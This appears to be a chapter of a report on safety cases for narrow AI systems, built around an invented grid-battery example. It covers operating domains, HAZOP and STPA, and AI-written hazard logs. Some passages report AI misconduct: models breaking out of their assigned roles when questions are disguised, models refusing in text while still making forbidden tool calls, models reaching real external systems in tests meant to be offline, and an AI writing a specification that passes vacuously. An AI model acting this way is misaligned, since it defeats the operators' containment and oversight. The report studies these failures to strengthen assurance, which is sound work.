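Critics have asked what fraction of economically valuable work anyone could specify in this way. They also see advocates as inconsistent for using closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of highly capable general AI, which works largely in natural language, to argue that it matters.

ARIA's first thesis gives figures relevant to the critics' question, although they are assumptions in a simplified model. Dalrymple imagined the leading players in AI agreeing to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until the world was safe enough to lift the restriction. He estimated that agreeing would become rational if the wait was under 15 years and the restricted systems meanwhile earned more than 5% of the profit of unrestricted AI. He put the perceived share at 3% now and 6% after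 a successful programme, and the true share after a successful programme at 20%, which would still mean giving up four-fifths of the profit during the wait.

Defenders answer that a small share of tasks can include the important ones. A failure in a power grid or a hospital pump does far more harm than a bad restaurant recommendation, so assurance is most valuable in critical infrastructure. Defenders argue that narrow applications also help with the wider danger, because hardening these systems would limit the damage that a hostile person or a rogue AI could do with a general model. They add that one general method could produce many narrow applications, which together could cover a wide range of tasks.

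In its new strategy, ARIA relies on the infrastructure argument and largely gives up on restricting general AI. This removes much of the inconsistency. ARIA also concedes part of the critics' case, because the most capable models will mostly operate outside any gatekeeper.

There is less evidence about what buyers want. Critics expect firms to prefer a general agent that does many jobs fairly well to a certified system that does one. The release of ever more capable general models, which ARIA cited when it changed course, fits this view, but it is evidence of what developers sell and doesn't show what a grid operator would accept in a control room. PSAL Oxford's account of operators who will not adopt learned controllers without guarantees and the SAILS team's interviews both suggest that there is demand for certified systems, though neither documents a purchase. The cancelled second phase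 would have been a better test of that demand.

Defenders also expect AI to make formal modelling less laborious. The best precedent is HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Ammann recounts that the formally verified components its engineers used, including the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew steeply with the size of the software, an obstacle Ammann expects AI to remove. She cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

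That result shows that AI can do long programming tasks. It is weaker evidence that AI can model a grid or a patient, because the toolkit already existed and the AI's version could be compared with it. ARIA is now testing the claim more directly for software. It has given £22 million to eight projects that will use AI to help write machine-checked proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. Under the current terms for new applicants on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams work in eight-week sprints and a separate team attacks each verified system.

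Lower costs would make the approach practical for some tasks but not others. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs £5 million to model, specify and verify one application. Firms will pay for this only where the assurance is worth more than that to them. If AI cuts the cost to £500,000, a small water company or a regional hospital might find it worthwhile too. The saving would not help with open-ended advice, where the obstacle is not knowing what the advice will lead people to do. People would also still have to check what AI drafts. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit carefully.

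## Defining the operating domain and keeping the system inside it

Once a team has chosen a narrow task, it must write down the conditions in which the AI system may do it, because the rest of the safety case assumes them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, argues that if a system operates outside its domain, every later guarantee lapses, even if the machine could physically cope. In the paper's example, a robot can steer through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from doing so at certain hours. The written domain must therefore cover permission as well as physical conditions.

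### Writing the domain down

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), sets out an eight-stage method for doing this. It is meant for machines such as self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots, but its steps also suit a stationary system like the grid battery. The team defines the operating context, finds hazardous scenarios, decides in outline how the system will stay safe, turns that outline into requirements, designs the system, looks for failures that the design introduces, plans for operation outside the domain, and verifies the result. The team returns to earlier stages whenever a later one reveals something new.

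The first stage begins with the system's autonomous capabilities, meaning what it does without a person in control. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries small packages around an office but cannot load or unload them, so the safety case relies on a person to load them safely. Where a person and the machine share a job, the team has to state who is responsible for what. For the battery, the utility might write that the scheduler sets the charging and discharging power, while a technician reconnects the battery after a fault.

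Next the team describes the operating domain in a document called the operational domain model. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the York group avoided "operational design domain", the term for self-driving cars, because the method applies to more than vehicles. The operational domain model lists conditions, such as an air temperature between −10 and 40 °C. A separate environment model predicts how the surroundings respond to the system.

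Choosing the level of detail is the hard part. If the office robot's domain model lists only "doors", it omits that some are glass, which LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) may fail to detect. A model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list children separately from adults. But every added detail multiplies the combinations engineers have to analyse. Ten conditions with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations; with five values each, they give nearly ten million. The model should also include things the system encounters that are unrelated to its job, such as a cleaner who props open the battery container's door.

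The team then describes operating scenarios, which are sequences of scenes. A scene is a snapshot, such as a robot in a corridor that staff also use. In one scenario, the robot and a member of staff might approach the same blind corner from opposite directions. A scenario for the battery might begin on a hot afternoon, continue with a sudden rise in demand and end with a cooling fan stopping. Engineers look for hazards only in the scenarios the team has listed. A battery in a locked container has far fewer possible scenarios than a city street, where Hawkins and colleagues accept that no team can list them all.

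Each of these documents needs validation. The team agrees on the concept behind the capabilities with the system's stakeholders. Reviewers check that the domain model has the right scope and enough detail. For the scenarios, Hawkins and colleagues recommend using reviewers with varied experience, running simulations to help them picture the same events, and checking records from systems already in use for events the list omits. Finally, the team assembles the results into an argument with three main claims: the domain model includes everything that could affect safety, it describes each item in enough detail, and the list of relevant scenarios is complete and correct.

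For a new kind of system, which has no field records, the claims about completeness rest mostly on the reviewers' judgement.

### Detecting the boundary

Some operators can control the surroundings well enough that the system rarely leaves its domain. McDermid and colleagues give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, whose driverless trains have a good safety record. Barriers keep people off the tracks, and a signalling system controls the traffic. They consider it unrealistic to assume that a system on open roads or in a field will always stay inside its domain. The safety case then has to show that the system can tell when it is leaving.

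The boundary of the operating domain may be vague. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a farm robot may work in rain but not in snow. Rain can turn to sleet and then to snow, so the robot needs a rule for when to stop. The domain may also have gaps. An AI system that finds tumours in scans might have enough training data only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. A simple check that the patient is between 40 and 85 would admit a 55-year-old, even though nobody has shown that the system works for patients of that age.

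Often the system cannot measure a condition directly and has to use a proxy. A car might judge heavy rain by whether its automatic wipers have switched to their fast setting. This is acceptable if the wipers switch well before the rain reaches the domain's limit. Sensors also drift, give noisy readings and take time to respond, so engineers set the working limit inside the true one. A drone that can fly safely in winds up to 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 might have a working limit of 12 km/h. When conditions hover around the limit, the system might switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". Engineers can prevent this by keeping the status at "outside" for a minimum time after each crossing.

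The margin can depend on how uncertain the system is about its surroundings. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes estimating the probability that conditions are outside the domain and using it to set cautious thresholds. The final decision to allow or stop an action follows a fixed rule, because randomness would make the records harder to audit.

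Hawkins and colleagues ask for evidence about four situations: approaching the domain's boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each, the system might detect the boundary too early or too late, miss it, report one that isn't there, or keep its last answer for too long or too short a time. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so the team may also need simulation and analysis.

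### Responding safely

A system that has detected the boundary of its operating domain needs a safe response, which Hawkins and colleagues call a minimum risk strategy. A robotic submarine that sinks below its permitted depth can rise again, but a car in extreme weather cannot change the weather and must reduce the risk some other way. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can enter a "safe mode", turning its solar panels to the sun and listening for commands.

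The obvious strategy, handing control to a person, is often weak. Experiments have found that a driver may need about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over an automated car. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, and without practice they lose the skill to take over. They also tend to receive control when conditions are unusually difficult. An operator who misunderstands what the machine is doing may even override a safe action. For a system that has to respond within seconds, switching to a simple, separately assured backup controller is usually easier to defend.

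For the grid battery, the utility might write the following limits and responses, all of them invented.

| Condition | Limit in the safety case | How the battery detects a breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | −10 to 40 °C | Two thermometers, with working limits of −7 and 37 °C | Backup controller sets power to zero and keeps the cooling on |
| Cells | One named model of cell | Identity code from each module at start-up | Battery stays disconnected until an engineer approves it |
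| Price and demand data | Less than ten minutes old | Time stamps | Backup controller sets power to zero |
| People | Nobody inside the container | Door switch | Battery disconnects, and only a technician can reconnect it |

The row on cells covers the failure in the earlier calculation, in which a technician fits cells of a different chemistry and the scheduler keeps running. The identity code is a proxy for the chemistry, and a repaired module might carry the wrong code. There must also be evidence that the responses are safe. For example, zero power is safe in a heatwave only if the cooling has its own supply.

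Returning to normal operation has its own risks. Hawkins and colleagues describe an autonomous ship that might repeatedly hand control to its crew and take it back as the width of the seaway varies. They also list transitions that should never happen, such as a system under human control switching itself to autonomous operation while still outside its operating domain.

### A model trained only for the task

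Engineers can also enforce the domain by restricting the AI system's inputs and outputs. Suppose the battery scheduler is a small neural network trained only on past prices, demand and temperatures. It receives a fixed list of numbers and produces one number, the power for the next five minutes. Ordinary code rejects inputs outside their permitted ranges and caps the output. The computer has no internet connection, and the scheduler cannot change its own limits.

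Most of these limits are controls outside the network, so an auditor can check them easily. The network has no means of sending an email or writing a program, and it did not learn to do either in training. The main remaining danger is that it may output a bad number when its inputs differ from its training data. Checks on incoming data and on each proposed action guard against this.

### A general-purpose model in a narrow role

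The utility might instead give the job to a general-purpose language model, which could also read maintenance notes and explain its decisions in English. The developer would typically write instructions that describe the role and tell the model to refuse everything else, but the model would still have all its other abilities.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well instructions confine a model to a narrow role. It covered 21 roles, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and measured how often models refused off-topic questions. Most of these were harmless exam questions, so answering them would do no damage but would show that the model had left its role. The researchers also disguised the questions to look relevant.

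| Model (English questions) | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 70% | 4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Answering one disguised off-topic question could make a model less likely to refuse later ones. In a human-resources role, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at first, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised question. Adding a reminder of the role after each question raised its refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%. A similar reminder reduced the share of legitimate questions that a smaller Gemini model accepted from 97% to 57%.

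These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In the best result in the table, about 1 disguised question in 120 still got through, so a public assistant that received 120 such questions a day would leave its role about once a day. Lei and colleagues also caution that a high score is necessary but not sufficient, and they found another disguise that got past GPT-5 and a Claude model.

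A refusal in words may not stop the action either. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports tests of six models that could call software tools in fields such as finance, law and education. In some cases, a model refused a request in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even when the instructions stressed safety, this happened 219 times, 108 of them in legal tasks. With neutral instructions, the models' tool calls were safe in only about a fifth of education tasks on average, and in 54% of legal ones. A safety case therefore needs evidence about what the system can do, which transcripts of refusals don't provide.

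Developers can supply that evidence by restricting the system's tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which may be able to run any command or browse the internet, from domain-specific agents, which have only the tools for their job. An airline agent, for example, might only be able to look up bookings, cancel tickets and issue refunds. The researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found five with checkable rules that applied to an agent across all its tasks. All five concerned domain-specific agents.

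Hong and colleagues then examined 126 requirements for a customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly always with simple checks. For example, the airline agent must not cancel a flight the passenger has already taken. When rules like this appeared only in the model's instructions, agents broke at least one in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the benchmark and model. On the customer-service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 cut violations of safety and security rules from 52% of runs to 20%, which is still far too many for most safety cases.

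The 74% figure is a rough guide, since it comes from three benchmarks, and AI models wrote the rules for the medical one. The remaining requirements concerned things like tone, invented facts and judgement. For instance, one rule forbids the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and code cannot reliably decide what counts as asking. Developers can replace this rule with a cruder one that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". An auditor can easily check the cruder rule, but it will annoy some customers.

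*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of language models that help run computer networks, similarly concludes that reliability depends heavily on the control system around the model, especially once the model can change settings as well as read them. That system determines what the model can observe, which tools it can call and what stops an unsafe action.

### Proving that the boundary holds

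Code that enforces the limits can have errors, so a developer may want a proof that it works whatever the model does. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives such a proof for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents. The framework receives the model's chosen action and carries it out. The proof covers four types of action and a policy with three rules: the agent reads files only in its own workspace, calls only tools on a permitted list, and stops after a set number of steps.

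The proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions. It assumes nothing about the model's training, intelligence or intentions, so the result covers a hostile model as well as a mistaken one. At each step i, the framework is in a state sᵢ, receives an action aᵢ, produces an outside event eᵢ (possibly "nothing happens") and moves to state sᵢ₊₁. Write Π for the safety policy. The theorem guarantees that

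Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i, for every possible sequence of actions.

Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified model of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then show that the detailed model starts in a matching state, and that each step it can take matches a step of the simplified model with the same action. The detailed step must also obey the policy whenever the simplified one does. By induction, the detailed model never breaks the policy. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified the result and compiled the code into Python.

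The guarantee is strong only if the permitted actions are narrow, such as "set the power to a value between −1 and 1 megawatt" for the battery. If the agent is permitted to "run any command on this computer", a proof that it performs only permitted actions guarantees almost nothing. PocketFlow is also deliberately minimal, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on frameworks with dozens of action types.

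Applying the theorem to a real system requires a further assumption, called effect exclusivity, that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the verified interface. A forgotten network connection or a flaw in the operating system would break this assumption without affecting the proof, so the paper also recommends sandboxing. Users must also trust Dafny, its compiler and the small piece of code that passes the model's actions to the framework. The proof does not cover timing, hardware faults or interactions between programs running at the same time.

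Developers can assume a limit on a system's operating domain that is not actually in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open since at least April, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew until July. Anthropic concluded that checking every access path beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

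The safety case for a narrow system should include "no internet connection" as a claim with its own evidence, and telling the model that it has no connection doesn't count as evidence. Before the battery goes into service, an engineer could try to reach outside addresses from the scheduler's computer, then repeat the test after every software update or repair.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only the agent's actions and their recorded effects, not whether the agent is truthful, deceptive or manipulative. To judge that, a program would have to interpret the agent's words. If the battery's AI can send messages to the control room, a proof might limit who receives them and how long they are, but it could not show that "cooling system normal" is true. A developer could remove free text from the permitted actions and have the control room read the sensors directly, but this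 would also remove the English explanations that made a language model attractive.

The policy can also fail to express what people want. Moon and Varshney used AI models to write their specifications and proofs, starting from a template with a record of tool calls and a list of permitted tools. They tried this on an agent that retrieves documents. The important rule was that the agent should read only permitted documents, but the template had no place to record documents. In one version of the experiment, the AI had access to the agent's code, identified the mismatch and left the record of tool calls permanently empty. The safety rule "every recorded tool call is on the permitted list" was then true whatever the agent read, because there were no recorded calls to check.

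Dafny accepted the proof, although the proof placed no limit on which documents the agent could read. The specification had also passed three automatic quality checks, including one meant to catch specifications with no content, but that check examined a different part of the proof. When the AI could not see the code, it used the record of tool calls to stand for documents, and the rule had real content. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each safety rule applies to something that can happen in the system. An auditor could look for the same fault without reading the proof by asking the developer for an example of an action that each rule would block.

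## Finding the hazards and writing them as a specification

A rule can block real actions and still miss an important hazard. In the grid battery example, which uses invented numbers, omitted hazards were the largest source of risk, so the safety case depends heavily on how engineers draw up the list of hazards. They usually start with an established method. Two widely used ones, HAZOP and STPA, give a team fixed questions to ask about every part of a system or every command in it.

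### HAZOP

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A small team divides the plant into parts and writes down the purpose of each, such as "fans blow outside air over the cells whenever the battery charges or discharges". The team then combines a quantity, here the airflow, with each of a standard set of guide words. Each combination describes a way the part could deviate from its purpose, and the team asks what could cause that deviation, what would follow and which safeguards already exist.

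| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No airflow | A fan stops | Cells overheat |
| Less | Too little airflow | A filter clogs | Cells heat faster than expected |
| More | Too much airflow | Fans stick at full speed on a winter night | Cells fall below freezing |
| Reverse | Air flows backwards | A technician swaps two wires during a repair | Warm exhaust air returns to the cells |
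| Other than | Something other than clean air | Smoke drifts in from a nearby fire | Soot settles on the electronics |

The guide word "more" helps here because extra cooling sounds harmless, and people might not think to ask about it.

HAZOP examines the physical parts of a plant and what flows between them. It is less suited to accidents in which every part works. For example, the fans, thermometers and scheduler could each work as designed while the battery charges frozen cells.

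### STPA, applied to the battery

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, examines commands and feedback, partly to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as a chain from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and then to the constraints that prevent them. The battery example below has four steps, and all its numbers are invented.

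First, the utility's team names the losses it wants to prevent, here an injury or a spreading fire. Then it lists the hazards, which are states of the battery that could lead to one of those losses, such as a cell above 60 °C. A broken thermometer is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and the team identifies causes last.

Second, the team draws the control loop. The scheduler sends a power setting to a converter, which charges or discharges the cells, and thermometers send readings back to the scheduler. The drawing already shows two gaps. The scheduler receives no cell voltages, and nothing in the container measures gas.

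Third, the team asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four standard answers, and for the power setting they might be:

- The scheduler fails to send a command. It crashes in hot weather, and the converter keeps charging at the last setting.
- It sends a harmful command. It charges the battery while a cell is below freezing, which can deposit metallic lithium inside the cell and later cause a short circuit.
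- It sends a command at the wrong time. It cuts the power two minutes after a cell has passed its limit.
- A command lasts too long or ends too soon. It holds full power for five minutes although a fan stopped in the first.

Fourth, the team works out why each of these might happen. Suppose electricity is cheap on a windy winter night, so the scheduler charges the battery. A cell near the door has frozen, but even though nothing has broken, the thermometers don't detect it because they are in the middle of the container, where the cells stay warm.

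The team records the results in a hazard log. A real log would also list the person responsible for each entry and the evidence that its constraint works.

| | Hazard | Unsafe command | How it could happen | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | A cell is above 60 °C | Full power continues after a fan stops | The scheduler acts only every five minutes | A separate check reads temperatures every ten seconds and cuts power at 55 °C |
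| H2 | The battery charges while a cell is below 0 °C | Charge | No thermometer on the coldest cells | Move the thermometers, and block charging if any reads below 3 °C |
| H3 | A cell is above its maximum voltage | Charging continues when the fullest cell is full | The scheduler receives no voltages | The converter stops charging when any cell reaches its limit |
| H4 | Flammable gas collects in the container | Charging continues after a damaged cell starts to release gas | Nothing measures gas | A gas detector disconnects the battery and starts a vent fan |

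Gas is not one of the scheduler's inputs, so a team that began with those inputs could easily omit H4, the hazard missing from the specification in the earlier calculation. With STPA, the team starts from the losses and therefore has to ask what could cause an explosion.

### Hazardous scenarios

The scheduler can also be wrong about the state of the battery. Hawkins and colleagues deal with such errors in the second stage of their method for autonomous systems. For each operating scenario, the team finds the points where the system makes a decision and lists its options. A robot that meets an object in its path can continue, slow down, steer around it or stop. The team combines each option with what is in the path and what the robot believes is there. If the robot fails to detect an object in its path and continues, it hits the object.

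A false detection can also cause harm, such as when a self-driving car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there and is hit from behind. Leaving things as they are is also a decision, and an insulin pump that keeps its infusion rate steady while the patient's blood sugar rises creates a hazard.

Hawkins and colleagues write each hazardous scenario in a standard form that gives what the system is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings, and the decision. For the battery, one would be "the battery is following its price schedule, a cell is below 0 °C, and the scheduler charges". They leave out the system's belief because a false belief is only a possible cause. One entry therefore covers both a scheduler that misreads the temperature and one that reads it correctly and charges anyway, so an auditor has a shorter list to check.

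For each hazard, the team can also record how severe the outcome might be and what would make it worse. A robot that bruises an adult might break a small child's bones, and a wet floor lengthens its stopping distance. Finally, the team validates the list, for example by asking an independent, qualified person to review it or by simulating the scenarios. In the safety case, the team then claims that it analysed every relevant decision and interaction and that validation gave confidence in the result.

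### How complete such lists are

Nobody has the true list of hazards for a real system, so researchers compare lists with one another or with problems found in other ways, such as through incident reports. Potts, Anderson and colleagues did both in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), which studied a London service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They formed two groups of five staff with matching jobs. One group spent two hours on SWIFT, a structured brainstorming method built on "what if" questions. The other spent six hours on HFMEA, a hospital version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team asks how each step of a process could fail.

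The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the HFMEA group found 72. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks had a full match on the HFMEA list, and another 11 had a partial match. The HFMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further, and none of those 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. If partial matches count as half, HFMEA found 37% of the risks on SWIFT's list. If the 72 risks it found are also 37% of all the risks in the service, the total is about 195. With a correction for small samples, Potts and colleagues put the total at about 190. The two lists contain about 110 different risks, so about 80 would be on neither.

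This estimate assumes that the groups worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. But the groups shared facilitators and a diagram of the service, and some risks are more obvious than others. Both factors would increase the overlap, so the true total could be higher. The estimate could also be too high if the groups described the same risk in different words and the match was missed.

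Both groups also missed problems that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had found serious risks in communication with other services, particularly family doctors. The diagram covered only work under the service's own control, so both lists largely omitted these risks. The HFMEA group raised the issue of patients' understanding of their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the method's structure.

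The two groups used different methods, but people using the same method also disagree. In 2009, two hospital teams in England each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the teams' findings with incident reports from the same hospitals for the three years to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports. HAZOP's guide word "no" and STPA's question about missing commands both prompt a team to consider this kind of failure, although neither study tested those methods.

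Incident reports are also an incomplete check. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), which uses a database of voluntary aviation reports, notes that such reports are biased towards hazards that people noticed and survived, so catastrophes are under-represented. A list that covers every reported incident may therefore still lack the worst hazard.

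These were small studies of hospital work, which depends heavily on people, and most participants in the warfarin study wanted more time. Engineers may do better with a battery, because its physics is well understood and it has few parts. But the results give little reason to trust a list from one team or one method. They also suggest that the utility's team should look beyond the scheduler's wiring diagram when deciding what the analysis covers.

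Teams also disagree about which hazards matter most. FMEA teams often score severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. Shebl and colleagues object that the scores only rank failures, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A failure that scores 3, 8 and 8 gets the same total, 192, as one that scores 8, 3 and 8, although the second is far more severe. People also score the same failure differently. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 ways that lung treatment could fail, and for half of them the scores on at least one scale differed by more than 5 points. A specification that states a maximum frequency for each hazard avoids the multiplication, but people still have to choose the frequencies.

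### Hazard lists from language models

A language model can write a hazard log in minutes, but the log can look very much like an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the piping diagram of an industrial process, asked for a complete HAZOP, and compared the results with a worksheet prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% on a measure of similarity to the experts' text, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures and varied little.

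Results for STPA are also mixed. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT analysed a satellite and could not produce one hazard that met the definition in the method's handbook. Even after a correction, it listed component faults, such as a failing processor, instead of the states of the whole satellite that the handbook requires. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tried ChatGPT on emergency braking and electricity demand management, and concluded that it may be too unreliable to use without human intervention. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in ChatGPT and Gemini when they worked alone. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), however, reports high accuracy when models complete individual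 STPA tasks in software built for the purpose. The tests used real analyses by engineers and researchers.

Most of these results concern whether the output is correct. There is less evidence on whether it is complete, which matters just as much for a safety case. *HARNESS* (2025) describes a system that writes hazard reports for high-risk work at US Department of Energy sites. Twenty of its reports averaged 5 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3 for completeness, partly because they missed risks specific to the facility. GPT-4 assigned the scores and may also miss such risks, so the completeness score could be too high.

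Many of the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write more valid scenarios. A better model would still need somebody to tell it that the filter on one particular battery clogs every autumn.

An AI draft can also change what people look for. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from a draft tend to think in its categories and spend their time checking its entries. They also doubt hazards that the AI did not mention, and managers allow them less time because the draft arrived so quickly. In the paper's model, these four effects multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers working alone find 60% of the hazards, an AI finds 50%, and their misses are independent. If they work separately, together they find 80%. If the engineers read the AI's draft first, and each effect reduces what they find on their own by a fifth,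 their share falls to about 25% (0.6 × 0.8⁴). The combined total is then about 62%, barely more than the 60% the engineers would have found without the AI.

Siddique derives his results from assumptions and from general research on automation, so the size of these effects in hazard analysis is unknown. He cites a field experiment on 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Anchoring is a plausible danger, so the order of work matters. The utility could have its engineers and the AI write separate logs and then merge them, or have the engineers write the log first and then ask the AI what they missed.

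The AI tool can also introduce hazards into the process. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such tools and finds, for example, that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or that the tool could send out a report with unresolved errors.

### Two entries as formal statements

Before anyone can prove that the battery satisfies the log, engineers have to turn its entries into exact statements. H2 describes a state that must never occur. Let Tᵢ(t) be the temperature of cell i in °C at time t, and let p(t) be the battery's power, which is positive when it charges. The statement is:

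For every cell i and every time t, if Tᵢ(t) < 0, then p(t) ≤ 0.

The words "every time" matter because the scheduler decides only every five minutes. A cell at 1 °C when charging starts could drop below freezing before the next decision, so the constraint in the log blocks charging below 3 °C. Whether a three-degree margin is large enough depends on how fast the cells can cool.

Tᵢ(t) is the true temperature, which may differ from the thermometer's reading. A rule about readings would be easier to enforce and prove, but the battery could satisfy it while a cell with no thermometer froze. The formal statement should describe the hazard, and the safety case should show that the thermometers are good enough to prevent it.

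H1 needs a probability. Simple code can always refuse to charge, but the temperature of a cell also depends on the weather and the fans. The utility's arithmetic allowed a probability of 0.0001 per year for breaking any listed limit. If H1 receives half of that, the statement is:

P(some cell i has Tᵢ(t) > 60 at some time t during the year) ≤ 0.00005.

The probability comes from the environment model, which includes the likelihood of heatwaves, fan failures and surges in demand. The statement has to include the period, because a limit of 0.00005 per hour would allow a cell to overheat about every two years.

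Translating the entry into a formula also forces choices that the English left open. A year in which one cell reaches 61 °C for a second counts the same as a year in which fifty cells reach 90 °C for an hour. If the utility wants to treat these differently, it needs a second line with a higher temperature and a lower probability. Auditors can debate such choices only if they read the formula correctly, and people often misread formulas.

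### Harm compared with doing nothing

Both of these statements are about the battery, while the requirement from Dalrymple's 2024 thesis is about people. It requires that the chance of the AI harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing be below 1 in 10,000.

The formula compares two runs of the world model, one with the AI in control and one in which the AI does nothing. The weather, equipment faults and movements of people are the same in both. A set of circumstances counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The total probability of such circumstances must be less than 1 in 10,000.

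Using the same circumstances in both runs separates the AI's effect from bad luck. But the second run exists only in the model. Accident records can show that a technician suffered a burn, but not what would have happened with an idle battery, so nobody can check the figure from accident counts alone.

Suppose the utility simulates 100,000 years of operation, again with invented results:

| What happens | Years | Does it count? |
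|---|---|---|
| The scheduler overheats a cell and someone suffers burns, but an idle battery would have been safe | 8 | Yes |
| A technician falls inside the container, whatever the battery does | 40 | No |
| A blackout harms patients at a clinic that a fuller battery could have supplied, but an idle battery would not have helped | 300 | No |

The scheduler passes because 8 in 100,000 is below 1 in 10,000. A second scheduler might always keep enough energy for the clinic, preventing the harm in all 300 of those years, but overheat a cell and burn someone in 12 years. It would fail because 12 in 100,000 is above the limit, even though people would be harmed in only 52 of its simulated years, compared with 348 for the first scheduler. The formula doesn't count harm that the AI prevents or could have prevented, so an AI that always did nothing would get a perfect score of zero.

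The formula also doesn't count how many people are harmed in each case, or cases where the AI worsens the injury of someone who would have been hurt anyway. Its probability covers the whole period the model simulates, so if that is the battery's 20-year life, the limit averages 1 in 200,000 per year.

Such a rule can be defended because it prevents an operator from justifying an injury to a bystander by pointing to benefits for other people, and because many people hold an operator more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent. Dalrymple's proposed gatekeeper would supplement the rule with a separate specification for success at the task, which for the battery could require storing enough energy for the clinic. A later version of the thesis also mentions calculating regret, which is how much worse the AI's choice turns out than the best available alternative. A limit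 on regret would penalise the first scheduler for leaving the clinic without power.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Engineers can measure how often the battery's cells overheat, estimate what a fire would do, and find out what risks people accept elsewhere. But these facts don't determine whether the limit should be 0.001 hazardous events per year or 0.002, because that depends on how much risk the neighbours should bear so that the utility can run the battery more profitably.

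Suppose the utility could cut the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 by running the battery at lower power, at a cost of £50,000 a year. It would pay about £56 million for each hazardous event avoided. This could be far too much if a typical event destroys one empty container, and reasonable if the battery stands beside a school. The calculation is easy once people agree on what an event might do, but they may still disagree about how to weigh the harm and who should pay.

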